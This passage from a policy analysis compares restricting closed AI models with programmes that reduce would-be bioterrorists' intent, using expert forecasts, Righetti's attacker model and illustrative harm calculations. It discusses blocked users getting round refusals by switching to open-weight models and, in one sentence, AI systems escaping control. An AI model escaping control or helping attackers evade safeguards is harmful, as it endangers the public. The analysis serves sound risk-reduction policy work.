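| Is there time to plan? | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Is the substitute at least as harmful? | Nearly, for common attacks | Nearly, for information | Yes if another supplier doesn't screen; otherwise slower and riskier |
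| Expected displacement | High | High | Moderate, and lower with wide coverage |

The predictors in the middle column suggest that if AI companies refuse dangerous biology questions, they will mostly send patient attackers to open models, as happens with hackers. Refusing is still useful where the closed model is much better at the task, but there is a stronger case for spending more effort on restricting the materials, which an attacker needs wherever the information comes from.

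### Small obstacles and short delays

Many people won't take the trouble to get around a block, although the argument so far depends on them doing so. Britain's paracetamol pack limit and Germany's helmet law were easy to get around, yet paracetamol deaths and motorcycle thefts fell. Running a large open-weight model is more trouble than visiting a second shop or bringing a helmet, because it takes expensive hardware or a rented server, some technical skill and the patience to fix what goes wrong.

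When a good substitute is available, safeguards reduce harm much more if even a small share of blocked attackers are unwilling to switch to it. In the example with an h of 0.94, safeguards reduced expected harm by 5% if every blocked attacker switched to an open model. If one in five gave up instead, the reduction would be 22%. Most of that reduction would come from attackers giving up, and very little from the open model being weaker.

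The people who give up are probably the least dangerous, in which case those figures are too optimistic. Someone who abandons an attack because the software is hard to install was probably not going to complete months of laboratory work. Blocking users should do more to deter impulsive violence, and crimes that a bored teenager might try once, than a planned catastrophe. Its effect will also shrink as other people make the alternatives easier to use. Companies already offer open models through ordinary websites, and the tools in the NCSC's warning save attackers from assembling their own.

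Delay also helps against people who never give up. If an ability would add a 5% chance of catastrophe each year once it spread without safeguards, keeping it behind safeguards for four months would avoid a one-time risk of about 1.7%. That is worthwhile if the delay has few downsides. Defenders can also use the time, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a short window for doing so. Four months may be long enough to find and repair many of the security flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit, but it is too short to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine.

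## Expert forecasts and a worked comparison

Forecasts are the only quantitative evidence on catastrophic misuse of AI. They also give rough values for some terms in the formula for total deaths.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then gave new estimates under various assumptions about AI. The table shows the median expert's answers, taken from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

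| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The experts considered the safeguards as a package. Developers of leading models would have to keep the weights private and guard against attempts to bypass the models' restrictions. DNA suppliers in major economies would have to screen customers and orders. By this estimate, the package removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89% of the extra risk.

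That is far more than the evidence on substitution suggests, and the assumption about private weights probably explains much of the difference. If every leading model is closed, blocked users have only weak substitutes. But in December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind. DNA screening would still hinder people who used an open model, but the 0.4% figure does not show how much of the benefit comes from screening.

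### Errors in both directions

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Before the results of Active Site's trial came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

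Forecasters may also not change their minds as they say they would. The experts in the first survey said the annual risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the later survey, but the 77 forecasters in that survey gave a median of 0.3%. The 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results lowered theirs to 0.2%. The two surveys asked different people, and the later one also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but neither difference obviously explains the fivefold gap.

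Forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, so part of the estimated risk does not involve intent to harm.

The same forecasters considered laboratory trials relevant but far from decisive. Their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

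### Broader forecasts of catastrophe

Forecasts of AI catastrophe in general vary even more, partly because they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about events that kill more than 10% of humanity. The median expert put the chance of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. These estimates cover accidents and AI systems that escape control as well as misuse.

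*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's survey of 272 experts, produced much higher figures. The experts gave a more than 10% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical, cost-effective safeguards. But the survey counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, and a cyberattack could do that much damage without killing anyone. MIT also reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

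AI systems now make such forecasts too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, compared with 2% from human experts. On ordinary questions, AI forecasters are about as good as the best human forecasters. In a contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), human professionals beat a team of AI forecasters by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

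Choosing between strategies requires a harder kind of forecast, about what would happen if a government adopted one policy or another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They are hard to score because only one of the policies is ever tried.

### A model that includes the wish to attack

None of these surveys reports a forecast of how much a programme to change motives would reduce the risk. The closest substitute is a model in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) that estimates the chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people in each of three groups by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year, and then by the chance that the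 virus spreads widely.

Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The last two rows of the table come from multiplying his central estimates.

| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | People with science or engineering degrees | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
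| Could make a virus, now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI coaching | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with AI coaching | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Share of the risk, now | About 75% | About 20% | About 5% |
| Share of the risk, with AI coaching | About 20% | About 60% | About 20% |

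The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model estimated a smaller increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%. All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI coaching runs from about 1,000 to 305,000.

The share of people who would try matters as much in the model as the share who could succeed, but it is one of the least certain estimates. Righetti bases it on past attempts to get biological weapons, attempts to assassinate American presidents and other rare kinds of violence. His range for biologists and science graduates extends at least tenfold in each direction, and he expects this uncertainty to be harder to reduce than the others.

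Righetti also assumes that more people would try if AI made success more likely, so he doubles the attempt rate for everyone except the biologists. Without that doubling, the risk with AI coaching would be about 40% lower. If he is right, an effective restriction also reduces the number of people who attempt an attack, because some would never consider a plan that looked hopeless. The formula for total deaths leaves out this benefit.

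### Two numerical cases

The comparison below uses the formula for total deaths, d × c × (1 − r × h), with d as the share of expected catastrophic harm that depends on the restricted AI. Every input is illustrative. The comparison covers one case in which blocked users have only weak substitutes and another in which they can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

| Input | Weak substitutes | Near-equal open model | Basis |
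|---|---|---|---|
| d, harm that depends on the AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | Guess, informed by expert forecasts |
| c, attempts that safeguards stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | Partly data, from tests of closed models |
| r, blocked users who switch | 0.5 | 0.9 | Guess |
| h, relative harm of the substitute | 0.3 | 0.9 | Partly data, from uplift trials and comparisons of models |
| **Fall in expected harm** | **34%** | **8%** | |

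The value of d could be much higher or lower. In Righetti's model, AI coaching accounts for about 86% of the risk that remains once coaching is available, so d would be at least 0.86. For the models in Active Site's trial, which did not clearly help novices, d might be close to zero. Raising d to 0.8 would increase the two results to 54% and 12%.

Suppose an intent-reduction programme reaches half of would-be attackers and persuades a fifth of those to give up. Expected harm then falls by 10% (0.5 × 0.2), whatever substitutes are available. The restriction is more than three times as effective as the programme when substitutes are weak, but slightly less effective when an open model is nearly as capable as the restricted one.

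Both of the programme's inputs are guesses, and probably optimistic. The assumed effect of a fifth is near the bottom of the range for Becoming a Man's effect on arrests for violent crime, but the boys in that programme were not planning mass murder. Reaching half of would-be attackers would be even harder, since only about 9% of people referred to Prevent agreed to take part. If the programme reached 9% of attackers instead of half, expected harm would fall by 1.8%, and the restriction would be more effective in both cases.

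The two strategies break even when d × c × (1 − r × h) equals 10%. With d = 0.5 and c = 0.8, that happens when r × h is 0.75. If 90% of blocked attackers switched, for example, the restriction would prevent more harm as long as the substitute was less than 83% as harmful as the original. If all of them switched, the limit would be 75%.

A government can use both strategies. If their effects are independent, the programme removes 10% of whatever harm the restriction leaves. With weak substitutes, 66% of the harm remains after the restriction and 59% after both, a combined fall of about 41%. With a near-equal open model, the combined fall is about 17%.

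The effects may not be independent. People who give up when a chatbot refuses may also be the easiest to persuade, so the two strategies may partly stop the same attackers. With weak substitutes, the combined fall could range from 34% if the two groups overlapped completely to 44% if they did not overlap at all.

### Results by type of attacker

A single set of inputs hides large differences between attackers, so the next table separates them by group. The values of d for novices and trained biologists come from Righetti's model, and everything else is a guess based on the case histories. The last column is the share of each group that a programme might reach multiplied by the share it might persuade.

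| Type of attacker | d | c | r | h | Fall from restricting AI | Fall from reducing intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice acting alone | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 33% | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |
| Trained biologist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% |
| Organised group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 3% | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% |
| State | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

On these inputs, restricting AI works best against novices and a programme works best among trained biologists. c is lower for biologists because they can more easily pass off a dangerous request as ordinary research.

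AI coaching would therefore change which strategy matters more. In Righetti's model, biologists account for about three quarters of the present risk from lone attackers, which favours screening and support in laboratories. With AI coaching, novices account for about four fifths of it. Weighting the first two rows of the table accordingly gives an overall fall in risk of 28% from restricting AI and 8% from reducing intent.

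That advantage also depends on the substitutes. If novices could get the near-equal open model, with r and h both at 0.9, their fall would shrink from 33% to 14%.

### Results over time

A company can add a filter to a closed model within days, and governments can also act fast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June 2026. Programmes that change motives start more slowly, but they keep their value when a comparable open model appears.

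The table assumes that the programme has no effect for two years, half its effect in the third and its full effect after that. The restriction's effect starts at 34% and drops to 8% when a near-equal open model arrives.

| Fall in expected harm | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Years 4–10 | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction, open model arrives after six months | 21% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 9% |
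| Restriction, open model arrives after three years | 34% | 34% | 34% | 8% | 16% |
| Programme | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Programme, with an open model after six months | 21% | 8% | 12% | 17% | 16% |

The last row combines the programme with the restriction in the first row. Its ten-year average is about what the restriction alone would achieve if the open model took three years to arrive. A government that cannot delay open models for that long could get a similar result by adding the programme, but only if the programme reaches half of would-be attackers.

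The averages are based on the assumption that the danger is the same every year. If it grows as AI improves, the later years should count for more, which favours the programme. If the next two years are the most dangerous, because defences are not ready, a programme that starts now will take effect too late.

The table also treats the restriction as a single event, although each new closed model opens a new gap. A company that always restricts its latest model could keep the benefit near 34% for attacks that only the latest models can help with, but the benefit would stay near 8% for attacks that an older open model can already help with.

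### Costs to the public and to legitimate users

Righetti values each life saved at about $8.75 million, a figure American officials use in cost-benefit analysis. Applying the percentages from the two cases to his estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year gives a rough value for each strategy.

| Strategy | Expected deaths prevented each year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction, weak substitutes | 4,800 | $42 billion |
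| Restriction, near-equal open model | 1,100 | $9 billion |
| Programme | 1,400 | $12 billion |
| Restriction and programme, weak substitutes | 5,700 | $50 billion |

These are upper limits on what a government should pay for this benefit alone. They are at least as uncertain as Righetti's estimate, but they still help check whether a programme could be affordable. To reach half of would-be attackers without identifying them first, a government would have to treat half the people in the model, or about 110 million. At $1,850 each, the highest annual price of Becoming a Man, that would cost about $200 billion, many times what this benefit is worth.

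The most a government should spend per person is far higher for biologists than for everyone else. Reaching half of the 150,000 biologists and dissuading a fifth of the attackers among them would prevent about 280 expected deaths a year, which justifies spending up to about $33,000 on each biologist reached. For everyone else, the limit is about $90 a person. It would be higher if the effect lasted several years or the programme also reduced ordinary crime. An intensive programme could therefore make sense for people who work with dangerous organisms, but only something as cheap as a few school lessons could for the general public.

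Restrictions cost little to run, so their main drawback is lost legitimate use, which is harder to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts think rapid progress could mean over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases. If restrictions on biology sacrificed even 1% of that benefit, they would lead to more than 10,000 additional deaths, about twice as many as the restriction prevents each year even when substitutes are weak.

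A restriction need not sacrifice that much medical benefit if vetted scientists keep full access, because much of the benefit would presumably come from companies and universities. The American order of June 2026, at the other extreme, cut off every foreign national, whatever they were using the models for.

Both strategies can intrude on privacy. Classifiers examine every user's messages, though no person has to read them. The intrusion is greater when a company keeps conversations for weeks, checks identities or reports users to the police. A programme that looks for potential attackers also intrudes on privacy, but school lessons for everyone require no surveillance.

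The figures above don't include the loss of privacy, and including it could change the ranking. When substitutes are weak, a filter on a closed model can prevent a lot of harm using little information about its users. Once a near-equal open model is available, raising the figure from 8% back to 34% would require a government to control what people download and run on their own computers, which would be far more intrusive.
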